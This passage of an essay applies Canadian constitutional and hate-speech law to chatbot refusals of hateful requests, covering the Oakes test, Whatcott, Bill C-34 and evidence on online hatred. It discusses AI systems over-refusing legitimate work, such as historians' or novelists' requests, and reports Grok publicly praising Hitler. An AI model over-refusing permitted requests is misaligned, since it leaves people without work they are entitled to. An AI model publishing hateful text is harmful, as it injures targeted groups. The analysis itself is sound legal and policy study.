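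The relevant right appears in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that Canada has joined. It covers the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information, so it expressly protects readers. Like section 1 of the Charter, Article 19 permits restrictions that pass a test.

| | Oakes test | Article 19 test |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | Prescribed by law | Provided by law, and clear enough for people to follow |
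| Acceptable aims | Any pressing and substantial objective | The rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals |
| Choice of means | Rational connection, then minimal impairment within a range of reasonable options | Suited to the aim, and the least intrusive means that would achieve it |
| Weighing | Harm to the right against the measure's benefits | In proportion to the interest it protects |

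The main differences are in the proof required. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in its *General Comment No. 34* (2011) that a state must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". Dickson required much less in *Keegstra*, where a serious risk was enough. But Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

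Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has already had outsiders apply this test to its rules. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded through a trust, began hearing appeals about posts in 2020. The board asks whether the rule was clear, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether removing the post was necessary and proportionate.

In 2021, an early case divided the Board much as *Keegstra* had divided the judges. It concerned a Dutch user's video of a child meeting adults dressed as Zwarte Piet, a traditional figure portrayed in blackface. The majority upheld the video's removal, reasoning that such images together create a discriminatory environment for Black people. A minority saw too little evidence linking this particular video to that harm. The dispute over how much proof is enough evidently remains when the test has a different name or is applied to a company.

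The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because the Board examines a finished post that has an author and an audience, while a chatbot refuses a request, often when nobody knows where the text would have gone. A company applying either test would have to judge how it expects the text to be used, which makes evidence about users' purposes more important and harder to get.

### What is missing without a court

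A company can copy the steps of the Oakes test into its policy document, but much of the test's force came from its use in court. In *Oakes*, the government had to persuade independent judges. Opponents in *Keegstra* brought up the Indigenous leader, the German prosecutions and the "Yankee Go Home" arrests, which the government would have preferred to leave out. A company reviewing its own rule hears from opponents only if it invites them.

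The burden of proof is also less useful when the party that bears it decides whether it has been met. The company holds most of the evidence, including the logs of refused requests, the filter's settings and the internal debates about them. An outsider can try some prompts, as El Touny did. She could see that Copilot refused, but not which mechanism caused the refusal or how many other people received the same reply.

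The remedies also differ. When section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act failed the test, it ceased to have any force, and Oakes benefited. A company that finds its filter too broad may leave it running because a fix is expensive. The Oversight Board offered a partial remedy, because Meta agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts, though not its policy recommendations. In 2022, for example, the Board ruled against the removal of an Instagram post in which an account devoted to queer Arab culture discussed Arabic slurs to reclaim them. The ruling settled that case, but it was largely up to Meta whether its rules and moderators would treat later posts better.

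A chatbot company could make up for some of what is missing by giving outside researchers its refusal logs with personal details removed, paying a critic to argue the users' side, and promising in advance to narrow any filter that fails the test. Each step would give outsiders more reason to believe the result, though the company would still not be a court.

### The rule or the single refusal

A company that accepts the Oakes test must still decide what to apply it to. The test examines a general rule and its effect on everyone the rule covers.

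Canadian courts use a different method when an official applies a general power to one person. It comes from *Doré v. Barreau du Québec* (2012). Gilles Doré, a Montreal lawyer, had written an insulting private letter to a judge who had criticised him in court. A disciplinary body reprimanded him, and he argued that this violated his freedom of expression. Justice Abella held that the full Oakes test was an awkward fit for such decisions. Courts should instead ask whether the decision-maker struck a reasonable balance between the Charter right and the purposes of the statute. Doré lost because the reprimand was a proportionate response to his letter.

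*Doré* depends on a decision-maker who weighed the right against the purpose and left reasons for a court to review. It seems to suit chatbots in that each refusal responds to one person's words, but a refusal may lack such reasons. A filter that blocks requests scoring above a threshold leaves only a number. A trained model may give an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what caused the refusal. No tribunal could review refusals one at a time for a product with millions of users.

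Judges in Canada have also criticised *Doré*. Two provincial law societies had declined to approve a law school proposed by Trinity Western University, a Christian university. In the 2018 litigation over those decisions, some members of the Supreme Court objected that *Doré* left it unclear who bore the burden of justification. This is a serious defect for a company judging itself, because the burden is one of the few parts of the test that it can adopt simply by promising to.

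It is better to test the general rule with the Oakes steps and to use single refusals as evidence about it. A sample of a thousand refusals would show what the rule does in practice, which its published wording may not. A separate appeal, closer in spirit to *Doré*, could then correct individual mistakes. The novelist whose villain the filter blocked may have a good complaint even if the rule as a whole is justified, so reversing that refusal would not prove that the rule was bad.

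### What Bill C-34 would change

Canada's Parliament is considering a law that would bring in the state, which has had no part in this argument so far. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and impose duties on social media and chatbot services above a certain size. The government would set that size later.

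Section 49 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require the operator of a regulated chatbot to take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that it will communicate harmful content to a user. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, including content that foments hatred. It covers only chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, which probably describes most general-purpose products. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault calls the duty "very broad" in its summary, *Canada’s Bill C-34* (2026).

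According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the Commission could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of an operator's global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, a court could impose fines of up to $20 million or 5%. An operator could defend itself by showing due diligence.

If section 49 became law, a refusal that is now a company's choice could become compliance with the law. The government would have to justify the section itself under the Oakes test, whatever the company's status. The megaphone argument would also lose most of its force, because the state would be threatening to punish a company for lending a megaphone rather than declining to provide one itself.

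It is less clear that the Charter would bind the company directly. Obeying a regulation does not make a business part of the government, and *Eldridge* requires a specific government programme. The case for applying the Charter would be stronger if the Commission or the cabinet used section 50, which lets regulations prescribe particular measures, to dictate exactly what a filter must block. A court would probably review a Commission compliance order against one company under *Doré*, because the order would be an official's decision.

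A user refused after the bill passed also could not assume that the law was the reason, because chatbots already refuse many hateful requests. Comparing the same product's refusals before and after the bill passed, or in Canada and elsewhere, would help show how much the law had added to them.

### The missing clause

Under three subsections of the bill, an operator need not adopt measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". These subsections qualify the duty to keep children away from pornography, the minimum age for social media accounts, and the duty of social media services to reduce exposure to harmful content. Section 49 has no such clause. A chatbot operator could therefore rely on this protection when designing an age check for pornography, but not when deciding which hateful-sounding requests to refuse.

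Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes the protection more generously, saying that the Act does not require regulated services to do "anything" that disproportionately limits expression. DLA Piper likewise applies the limit to all measures. The bill's text supports neither statement for chatbots and hatred. Even for social media, the clause only means that operators don't have to limit expression disproportionately, and it doesn't forbid them to do so.

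The bill would give chatbot users some indirect protection. Its purposes include respecting freedom of expression and letting people benefit from chatbots, and the Commission must consider freedom of expression when it writes regulations and guidelines. A court could take these provisions into account when interpreting "adequate". But the bill lists factors for the Commission to consider when judging whether a social media service's measures are adequate, and it has no such list for chatbots. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a blog post by arcanistzed, proposes adding one that includes the risk of wrongly restricting harmless conversations.

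The bill's procedures have the same imbalance. Operators must let users flag hateful output and must report how many flags they receive, but the bill does not require a similar way to flag a mistaken refusal. A refused user could complain to the operator's designated contact person or write to the Commission about the operator's measures, but nobody would have to reconsider the refusal. Operators would have to publish safety plans that assess how well their measures reduce the risk of harmful content. The listed contents of these plans do not include a count of the legitimate requests those measures blocked. Accredited researchers could obtain some of the underlying data, which would at least help with the evidence that a company that judges its own refusals can now withhold.

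### The dispute over the bill

Supporters start from the weakness of leaving everything to companies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* cites people's use of xAI's chatbot Grok to generate millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. It objects that American companies made the safety decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. That is a good argument for transparency and outside scrutiny, but a weaker argument for the state penalising companies for hateful text.

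Most critics fear that companies will refuse too much. In a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group that wants Parliament to reject the bill, Hannaford (2026) argues that unclear duties and severe penalties will push companies towards "sanitized models", or out of Canada. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association expects providers to "over-comply" in ways that harm expression and privacy. It gave Parliament a similar warning about Bill C-63, the government's unsuccessful 2024 bill (transcript on openparliament.ca). These are predictions, but the incentive behind them is real. Geist (2026), in *The Bill C-34 Censorship Question*, observes that social media platforms would face large penalties for doing too little about harmful content but no express penalty for removing too much. I can find nothing in the chatbot duties that would correct this imbalance.

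Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supported a legal duty on platforms to act responsibly in testimony on 1 December, which he published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). But he objected that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. This is a basic difficulty for a proportionality test, because one can't tell whether a measure is the mildest that would work before anyone has chosen it.

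MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports one of the government's replies, that the bill jails nobody and does not require platforms to remove hate speech. They could reduce its reach instead. Taylor Owen, a co-author of the McGill chatbot audit, made the point by asking the committee, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" This reply is strong for social media but weaker for chatbots, which have no feed in which to rank an answer lower. A chatbot can add context or offer a milder version, but reducing the risk from a request to compose hateful text will often mean refusing it.

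The government also published a formal defence of the bill, in a Charter Statement that the law requires the justice minister to give Parliament for every government bill. This requirement is a small, legislated example of Mureinik's culture of justification. The Department of Justice's statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), reached the House of Commons on 19 October, more than four months after the bill. It lists freedom of expression among the rights the bill may affect, and states that it sets out possible justifications and is not a legal opinion.

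Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, found that most of the government's statement repeated the one for Bill C-63, apart from new material on age checks and the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. He wrote that the statement cited no studies or case law on the ban and identified milder alternatives that undercut the government's case. His criticism concerns the ban, not chatbots, but it illustrates how little a duty to give reasons achieves when nobody can reject bad ones. Parliament can only ask for the missing evidence, which a court could demand.

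The bill is still before the House of Commons heritage committee. Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. According to MediaPolicy.ca, one day of public testimony remained as of 5 December, with amendments to follow in the new year. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Government open to amending digital safety bill* that the culture minister, Marc Miller, thinks the bill's protections for expression are adequate but is open to "reasonable" changes. The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument over expression has been about social media and the definition of hatred. Extending the clause on disproportionate limits to section 49 would take one sentence.

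## The purpose of refusing and the meaning of hatred

A company that uses the Oakes test must first say what its refusals are for. The later steps assess a refusal against that objective, so the wording of the objective can determine the result before anyone looks at evidence. The company must also define hatred, because an aim of reducing hatred is vague if the word "hatred" is vague.

### Four possible objectives

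The most obvious objective of refusing is to reduce hatred in society. In *Keegstra*, the Supreme Court of Canada found that Parliament's purpose was to spare targeted groups pain and to reduce "racial, ethnic and religious tension", and perhaps violence. Reducing hatred resembles the second half of that purpose. But this objective is too broad, because almost any text that makes a reader think less of a group might add a little to the hatred in society. A company could therefore use it to defend a great many refusals and could rarely show what any of them achieved.

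Protecting targets from direct injury resembles the other half of Parliament's purpose, but it suits chatbots less well. A person who asks for an antisemitic poem is usually the only one who reads it, and the poem doesn't humiliate Jewish readers unless someone shares it. The objective fits better when a user requests a message mocking a colleague's race, or when a chatbot insults its own user. It would support a rule against harassment better than a general rule against hateful content.

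A company might instead aim to prevent mass campaigns. Parliament's offence does not depend on volume, and Keegstra taught one classroom at a time, but chatbots now let one person order hundreds of differently worded posts in an afternoon. This objective is also specific enough to test, because a company can look for campaigns and see whether its refusals disrupted them. However, it justifies fewer refusals, because someone who wants a single bigoted limerick is not running a campaign.

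The last candidate is that the company should not write hateful text. This would make the test trivial to pass, because it restates the means as the objective, which Canadian courts don't let a government do. It would also hide over-refusal. If a translated 1930s pamphlet counts as hateful text that the company has written, turning away a historian serves the objective as fully as turning away a propagandist. A company may sincerely not want to write such things, and that supports its right to refuse, but it doesn't give the Oakes test a separate purpose to measure the refusals against.

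A better objective would be to reduce the amount of text reaching the public that leads people to detest or vilify protected groups. This covers the social harm that concerned Parliament but not mere dislike. A refusal can fail to achieve it, for example if the user gets the same text elsewhere. The company could make preventing campaigns a separate objective with its own rules, such as limits on volume. It shouldn't switch between objectives to suit the argument, for example by citing scale when a critic asks who was injured.

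### How *Whatcott* narrowed the meaning of hatred

In *Saskatchewan Human Rights Commission v. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada decided which words of a law to uphold based on what it took the law's objective to be. William Whatcott distributed four flyers in Regina and Saskatoon in 2001 and 2002. Two attacked the discussion of homosexuality in public schools, and the other two were identical copies of a page of classified advertisements with handwritten comments. Four people who received the flyers at home complained. A human rights tribunal ordered Whatcott to stop distributing them and to pay the four complainants a total of $17,500.

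Saskatchewan's Human Rights Code banned any publication that exposes people to hatred, or that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of" them, because of a characteristic such as their sexual orientation. Justice Rothstein upheld the ban on exposing people to hatred and struck out the quoted words. He took the objective to be reducing discrimination, which hate speech encourages by lowering a group's standing among everyone else. He held that protecting the emotions of individual members from ridicule is not rationally connected to that objective, and that the quoted words also failed minimal impairment.

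This was a strict result at a step that courts usually treat as easy, and it depended on the objective Rothstein identified. The Code lists recognition of "inherent dignity" among its aims. If he had treated that as the objective, a ban on affronts to dignity would easily have connected to it.

Rothstein also refined the definition of hatred. In *Keegstra*, the Court had limited it to "the most severe and deeply felt form of opprobrium". In *Taylor*, a case from the same year about recorded telephone messages, Chief Justice Dickson had referred to "detestation, calumny and vilification". Rothstein dropped calumny, which means malicious falsehood, because falsehood is neither necessary nor sufficient for a message to expose a group to hatred.

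He explained that expression exposing a group to *detestation* tends to inspire enmity and extreme ill will, and that *vilification* presents the group as lawless, dangerous, unworthy or unacceptable. Earlier tribunals had identified typical signs of hate speech, such as blaming a group for society's problems, accusing it of a secret plot to control the world, equating its members with child abusers, or calling them animals.

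Under the resulting test, expression counts as hateful if a reasonable person who knows the context would think it likely to expose people to detestation and vilification on a prohibited ground. Judges have to put their personal views aside and consider the likely effect on an audience, because an idea can be repugnant without meeting the test. Someone may lawfully argue that a vulnerable group should have fewer rights, provided the argument does not expose the group to hatred. Satire and news reports about other people's hate speech would not usually count as hateful.

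The speaker's intention is irrelevant under this test, whereas the hate-promotion offence is narrow in large part because it applies only to people who promote hatred "wilfully". Rothstein accepted the difference because human rights law is meant to prevent discrimination rather than punish people for it.

A chatbot company can't adopt either approach unchanged. It sees only what the user types, so it can't investigate intention as a criminal court would, and often no audience exists yet. *Whatcott* is still the more useful model because it starts from the text and its likely effect. A company could refuse when a reasonable person who had read the conversation would expect the text, if used as the user appears to intend, to expose a protected group to detestation and vilification. That test would cover a hateful leaflet, but usually not a villain's speech in a novel or a moderator's question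 about a slur.

The reasonable person standard does not remove all disagreement. The tribunal and the first court to review its decision found that all four of Whatcott's flyers broke the law, the Court of Appeal found that none did, and Rothstein found that two did. As the law firm Fasken (2013) explains, those two flyers portrayed gay people as "a menace", equating them with disease carriers and predators, and called for their rights to be reduced. The other two, marked-up advertisements that accused a gay magazine of running ads for "men seeking boys", did not vilify gay people as a group.

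### Parliament's new definitions

The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026), Bill C-9, added a definition of hatred to the Criminal Code. It received royal assent on 18 June 2026 and came into force on 18 July. Section 319 now defines hatred as an "intense and extreme" emotion with a clear link to detestation and vilification. Under the section, a statement does not promote hatred solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". Both provisions largely codify what the judges had already said.

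Other parts of the Act change the law more. The Act created an offence of wilfully promoting hatred by displaying certain symbols in public, including the Nazi swastika, the SS bolts, a noose and the symbols of listed terrorist groups. It also repealed the defence for good-faith opinions on religious subjects, leaving three of the four defences available to Keegstra. It kept the rule that a prosecution for promoting hatred needs the Attorney General's consent.

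Bill C-34 would require chatbot operators to reduce the risk of harmful output. The text before the House of Commons of Canada defines "content that foments hatred" as content that expresses detestation or vilification of a person or group on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act and that is likely, "given the context in which it is communicated", to foment the same feelings in others.

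The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* objects that this definition omits the word "extreme". The foundation, which campaigns against the bill, says the government also tried to weaken the definition in Bill C-9 but backed down after criticism. It considers detestation and vilification too subjective for company employees to apply when a mistake could mean a large fine.

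The bill partly addresses the first objection by stating that "disdain or dislike" alone is not enough to meet the definition, and neither is discrediting, humiliating, hurting or offending people. This closely follows Rothstein's explanation of how detestation differs from milder feelings. A court would probably require extremity anyway, since Rothstein treated it as essential to the constitutionality of this kind of law. But an employee deciding what a filter should block will probably work from the bill's wording, and might notice that Parliament put "extreme" in the Criminal Code but not in the bill. Adding the word would remove the doubt and have little downside.

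| | Hate-promotion offence since Bill C-9 | Saskatchewan Code after *Whatcott* | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of feeling | "Intense and extreme", clearly associated with vilification and detestation | Extreme detestation and vilification | Detestation or vilification, beyond disdain or dislike |
| Speaker's intention | Must promote hatred wilfully | Irrelevant | Not part of the definition |
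| Effect on others | No proof needed that anyone came to hate | Likely to expose people to hatred | Likely, in context, to foment detestation or vilification |
| True statements | A defence if the accused proves truth | No defence | No stated exception |

The bill's reference to context is hard to apply to a chatbot. The immediate context of an answer is a conversation with one user. If that user already hates the group and has asked for propaganda, the answer may not foment any hatred in him, and the danger is what he does with it next. The definition doesn't specify whether the context includes that later use.

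It also has no exception for journalism, education or art, although the bill's definition of terrorist content does. A company could still argue that a history lesson containing Nazi slogans is unlikely to foment hatred in its context, but an explicit exception would be safer for the historian.

### What the companies' rules lack

Companies' own rules are generally less exact than any of these laws. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reviewed the policies of eight AI providers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They found that the restrictions on hate speech were mostly vague and "not anchored in explicitly defined legitimate aims". The think tank advocates free expression and judged the rules against international human rights law, a demanding standard for a company's terms of use. The companies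 may also have revised their rules since October 2025. Still, the lack of stated aims is a serious problem for anyone applying the Oakes test, because its later steps judge a rule against its aim.

A vague rule can also be broader than the law without appearing to be. Suppose a policy banned "hateful or demeaning content". "Demeaning" means much the same as "belittles", which the Supreme Court of Canada struck out of the Saskatchewan Code. The policy would cover a joke about the English as well as a leaflet calling for their expulsion. Because it does not mention publication, it would also cover text that the user never shows to anyone. The hate-promotion offence, by contrast, excludes private conversation, and the Saskatchewan Code applies only to published or displayed material.

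A company is free to adopt a wider rule than Parliament could. But it can't rely on the reasoning in *Keegstra*, which upheld a narrow rule. It would have to explain separately why its AI should refuse to write demeaning jokes.

Models' behaviour gives some indication of companies' unstated aims. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues put 64 lawful but controversial prompts to one model from each provider. Most of the models were more willing to produce an abstract argument than a social media post written from the user's point of view. The researchers suggest this may reflect greater caution about text meant for a wide public. If so, the models' behaviour fits an aim concerned with public harm better than one concerned with authorship, because the company's product writes both the argument and the post. This is only weak evidence, because the prompts were about contested political subjects rather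 than hate propaganda.

### Whether training can be "prescribed by law"

Section 1 of the Charter allows only limits that are "prescribed by law". A limit must have legal authority and be clear enough that people can adjust their conduct to it and judges can apply it. In *Whatcott*, the Supreme Court of Canada found in one sentence that a section of a statute met this requirement. A company has no law-making authority, so only the clarity requirement can apply to its rules.

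A trained tendency does not satisfy that demand by itself, since nobody can read it from the model's weights. Two wordings of the same request may get different answers, and an update can change both without notice. A user can learn roughly where the boundary is by trying different requests, but only by being refused. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem, because it may cite a rule that does not exist, as Meta's Oversight Board has found.

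Hate speech law is unpredictable too. Whatcott could not have known that judges would condemn two of his flyers, since the judges disagreed. Rothstein conceded that no objective standard completely eliminates subjectivity, but he answered that courts follow precedent and that a losing party can appeal when a judge departs from it without good reason. Whatcott could read the section in advance, and afterwards he could read why he had lost and argue that the reasons were wrong. Someone refused by a chatbot often has neither a precise rule to read nor reliable reasons to dispute.

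It makes more sense to treat training as a way of enforcing a rule. A police officer's habits are not law, even if they reliably predict whom he will stop, and we can criticise them by comparing them with the statute. A company could likewise publish a definition of hatred, with examples of what it covers and what it does not, and count any refusal outside that definition as an error. The company would then defend the published rule as its limit, and the model's behaviour would be evidence of how faithfully the company applies it.

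Outsiders can't currently check much of this. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that no provider disclosed its training data or its reinforcement learning process, the stage of training in which a developer rewards some answers over others and so decides what counts as harmful. If a company published the instructions it gives to the people who rate answers, others could see whether those instructions match the public rule.

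A company may worry that publishing a precise rule would show propagandists how to stay just within it. That is a good reason to keep a filter's numerical threshold secret, but a weaker reason to hide its definition of hatred, since Parliament publishes the Criminal Code even though propagandists can read it.

### Harsh criticism of a religion

Suppose a user asks for an essay arguing that a religion's scripture is false, that its treatment of women is cruel, and that the state should stop funding its schools. None of the Canadian definitions covers this essay, though believers may find it deeply offensive. In *Whatcott*, Rothstein endorsed another judge's view that free speech must leave room for a magazine article attacking a religious group's social policies. If the user then asks the chatbot to add that followers of the religion are liars who raise their children to be criminals, the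 essay moves from criticizing doctrine to vilifying people, and refusing that addition would be easier to defend.

Criticism of a religious practice is harder to classify. Whatcott argued that he had attacked sexual behaviour, not gay people. Rothstein answered that when conduct is crucial to a group's identity, attacks on it "stand as a proxy for attacks on the group itself". One could say the same of wearing a veil or keeping a dietary law. But this reasoning only identifies whom the expression targets. To be hateful, the expression must also expose that group to detestation and vilification, which an argument that veiling is oppressive need not do. A filter that treated every attack on a practice central to a group's identity as hateful would block most serious criticism of religion.

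The repeal of the religious defence makes companies more likely to be cautious. The Catholic Herald (2026) called the repeal the Act's most contentious element and described the defence as a shield for opinions based on sacred texts. The defence also covered opinions on religious subjects generally, so an atheist who verbally attacks a church has lost it too.

According to the Evangelical Fellowship of Canada's *Bill C-9 has passed. What will change*, the effect over time is unclear, though the justice minister has promised that people may still preach and teach in good faith. Parliament added a clause saying that the offence does not prohibit religious or political statements on matters of public interest unless the speaker "wilfully promote[s] hatred" by making them. The clause is circular because it permits only what the offence already permitted. If Dickson was right that people speaking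 in good faith rarely intend to promote hatred, the repeal is likely to lead to few additional convictions. A company would be misreading the law if it took the repeal as a sign that criticism of religion had become dangerous.

### A statistic about a group's crime rate

A user might also ask how often members of an ethnic group are convicted of violent crimes compared with the rest of the population. A plain answer with a source does not express detestation, so it does not meet the first half of Bill C-34's definition, whatever a reader might do with the number. A mistake in the number would not make the answer hateful either, since Rothstein held that falsehood alone is not enough. The chatbot should correct the mistake, and it can also explain what the figure leaves out, such as differences in age or in how heavily the police patrol an area.

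The same number can form part of a hateful message. Whatcott claimed in one of his flyers that gay men were 430 times more likely to get AIDS and three times more likely to abuse children. A judge in the Court of Appeal dismissed this as hyperbole in a debate about schools, but the Supreme Court restored the tribunal's decision against that flyer. Whatcott could not have defended the flyer by proving the figures, because the Saskatchewan Code has no defence of truth. Rothstein reasoned that a group deserves the same protection even when someone turns true statements into a hateful message. The Criminal Code does allow truth as a defence, so a person could defeat a criminal charge over statements that would still break the Saskatchewan Code.

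None of the definitions settles the case of a user who asks for a list of every recent crime by immigrants from one country, with no commentary, to post online. Each entry may be true and neutrally worded, yet the selection could suggest that the whole group is dangerous, and *Whatcott* allows that repeated attacks may matter more than a single remark. A criminologist might want the same list. If the company's objective is to reduce hatred in society, it has a reason to refuse anyone who mentions posting the list, but if its objective is to prevent campaigns, it could supply the list once and refuse to turn it into two hundred posts.

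## Rational connection when hateful text is cheap and available elsewhere

At the rational connection step, a company must show that its refusals help to reduce the hateful text that reaches the public. Canadian courts demand so little proof at this step that the company would probably pass, even though a refused user can get similar text from another chatbot, run a free model on his own computer, or write it himself. It is much harder to say how much good the refusals do.

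### How much proof a court would want

The Supreme Court of Canada's *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada Attorney General* (1995) has the fullest discussion of the evidence a government needs. Parliament had banned tobacco advertising, and two manufacturers argued that the government had no proof the ban would reduce smoking. The government relied on a New Zealand report that compared advertising restrictions and tobacco use in 33 countries. After a trial of more than a year, the judge found serious errors in the report's methods and gave it almost no weight, which left the government without direct scientific evidence.

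Justice McLachlin still found a rational connection between advertising and smoking. She held that when a law is meant to change human behaviour, its effects may be impossible to measure, and the government may then meet its burden of proof with "reason or logic". She cited *Keegstra* as an example, although she had dissented in that case. The government asked why tobacco companies would spend so much on advertising if it did not increase smoking.

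The tobacco companies answered that advertisements only persuade smokers to change brands. Critics of chatbot refusals similarly argue that a refusal only sends a propagandist to a different product. The tobacco companies lost this point partly because a market research study for one of them, Imperial Tobacco, recommended advertising aimed at "expanding the market, or at the very least, forestalling its decline". A chatbot company also has internal records that could help or hurt its case, such as how often users try again after a refusal.

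The tobacco law's ban on putting tobacco logos on other products failed even this lenient test. McLachlin found it hard to imagine how a logo on a cigarette lighter would make anyone smoke more. A company therefore needs a plausible reason for each kind of refusal, because a good argument for refusing to write propaganda does not justify a filter that also blocks a question about the dates of Ramadan.

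The advertising ban also exempted imported publications, and the government estimated that 65% of the Canadian magazine market would still contain tobacco advertisements. McLachlin thought this made the expected reduction in smoking less significant, but accepted that even a small reduction could greatly benefit public health. Her reasoning supports a company that refuses to write hateful text while its competitors still write it. However, a refused user wants the text and may well look for it elsewhere, whereas someone who stops seeing cigarette advertisements in a Canadian magazine doesn't go looking for them in an American one.

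Later cases made the government's task easier. *Harper v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2004) concerned limits on election advertising by groups other than parties and candidates. These groups could spend up to $150,000 nationally and $3,000 in any one district. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that because electoral unfairness is hard to measure, a "reasoned apprehension" that it would occur without the limits was enough. *R. v. Bryan (P.C.) et al* (2007) concerned a ban on publishing election results in parts of the country where people were still voting. The majority again accepted a reasonable fear of harm, supported by logic and some social science. But the Court split five to four in *Bryan*, and McLachlin, by then Chief Justice, dissented in both cases.

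Refusals must still contribute something to their objective, even if the contribution is small. In *Keegstra*, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a hate propaganda law would be irrational if it had "no impact" on Parliament's objectives or worked against them. Dickson thought the offence passed because it was one part of a wider effort against racism. A company can say the same of its refusals, which work alongside platforms' moderation and the criminal law.

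### From a request to a reader

A company defending its refusals has to claim that each of these things is true at least some of the time:

1. Without the refusal, the model would have written hateful text.
2. The user would have published it.
3. Other people would have read it.
4. The text would have made some of them detest or vilify the group.
5. Because of the refusal, the user does not publish an equivalent text.

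The easiest claim to overlook is that the user would have published the text. People ask chatbots for hateful text out of curiosity, to test the product, or to amuse themselves with a nasty joke. If the text would have stayed on the user's screen, refusing to write it doesn't advance the company's objective. The company rarely knows what a user would have done with the text, although some requests make it fairly clear. For example, a user who asks for fifty comments in the voices of fifty different people probably intends to post them.

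Sometimes the chatbot itself publishes the hateful text. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. Users had addressed it in public threads, where its replies appear under its own account. xAI deleted posts and apologised. xAI said a change to the system around the model had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts, and that the change was live for about 16 hours.

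Refusing has an unusually clear connection to the objective for a product like this, because answering a user also publishes the answer. Users could have obtained the same words from another chatbot, but they could not have published them under Grok's name. The episode also suggests that much depends on the product's instructions, because xAI said the underlying model had not caused the change in behaviour.

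There is good evidence that AI-made hateful material can reach large audiences. In 2025, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, documented 1,326 AI-generated images and videos targeting Muslims in India. They were posted by 297 accounts over two years and drew millions of interactions. The same year, the watchdog Media Matters found racist TikTok videos made with Google's video generator, Veo 3, some of which had millions of views. Google's rules already prohibited hateful content, but the company failed to enforce them in those cases.

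These were mostly pictures and videos, which are easier than text to recognise as AI-made. A hateful comment written by a chatbot looks like any other comment. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum, written to persuade rather than to spread hate. The forum's members did not find out until April 2025, after the experiment had ended. The shortage of documented campaigns using hateful text is therefore weak evidence that few exist, though it is no evidence that there are many.

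### Whether the text does harm

Dickson did not require the government to prove that a particular statement had caused anyone to hate, and a company could argue that it doesn't need such proof either. Evidence that hateful text has effects would still strengthen its case, and some of that evidence is fairly strong.

The best evidence comes from economists who compared places with more and less exposure to social media. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook was high, attacks increased more in towns where more people used social media. This link largely disappeared during internet and Facebook outages, which is hard to explain if the posts merely reflected existing anger, since that anger should have survived the outages.

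Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar but narrower effect in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), a study of the Russian network VK. Greater use of the network led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong.

Both studies support the claim that online hatred can contribute to violence. Neither shows what one more hateful text would do, because the researchers estimated the effect of a whole network, including its power to bring like-minded people together. Another post calling refugees criminals may not affect a reader who can already find a thousand. Refusal does more good if the text would have reached people who had not seen such material, or would have made a fringe opinion look popular.

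There is now little doubt that AI writes well enough to persuade people. Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), using GPT-3, an already old model. They took articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns, had GPT-3 write articles making the same claims, and surveyed more than 8,000 Americans. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version.

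The claims concerned foreign policy, and it may be harder to persuade people to hate their neighbours than to change their opinion about drone strikes. The researchers also measured agreement immediately after reading, which doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Even so, the result helps the company show that the text it refuses to write could do harm. It also helps the company's critics, because if a model's propaganda is only about as persuasive as a person's, a refused user can write his own with little loss of quality. He mainly loses time, which matters very little if he wants one text but a great deal if he wants a thousand.

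### The net effect of refusing

A company that reports only how many hateful requests it blocks leaves out what the users did next. A better measure is the *net effect*, which is the share of hateful requests that the company prevents from succeeding and that users do not make good elsewhere:

**net effect = share of hateful requests blocked × share of blocked requests not replaced by substitution**

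Suppose a chatbot blocks 90% of hateful requests, and users replace 80% of the blocked texts with equivalent ones from elsewhere. The net reduction in hateful text is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Improving the filter to block 99% raises the reduction only to about 20%. If users instead replace only 60% of the blocked texts, the reduction doubles to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show why perfecting a filter achieves little when users can easily go elsewhere.

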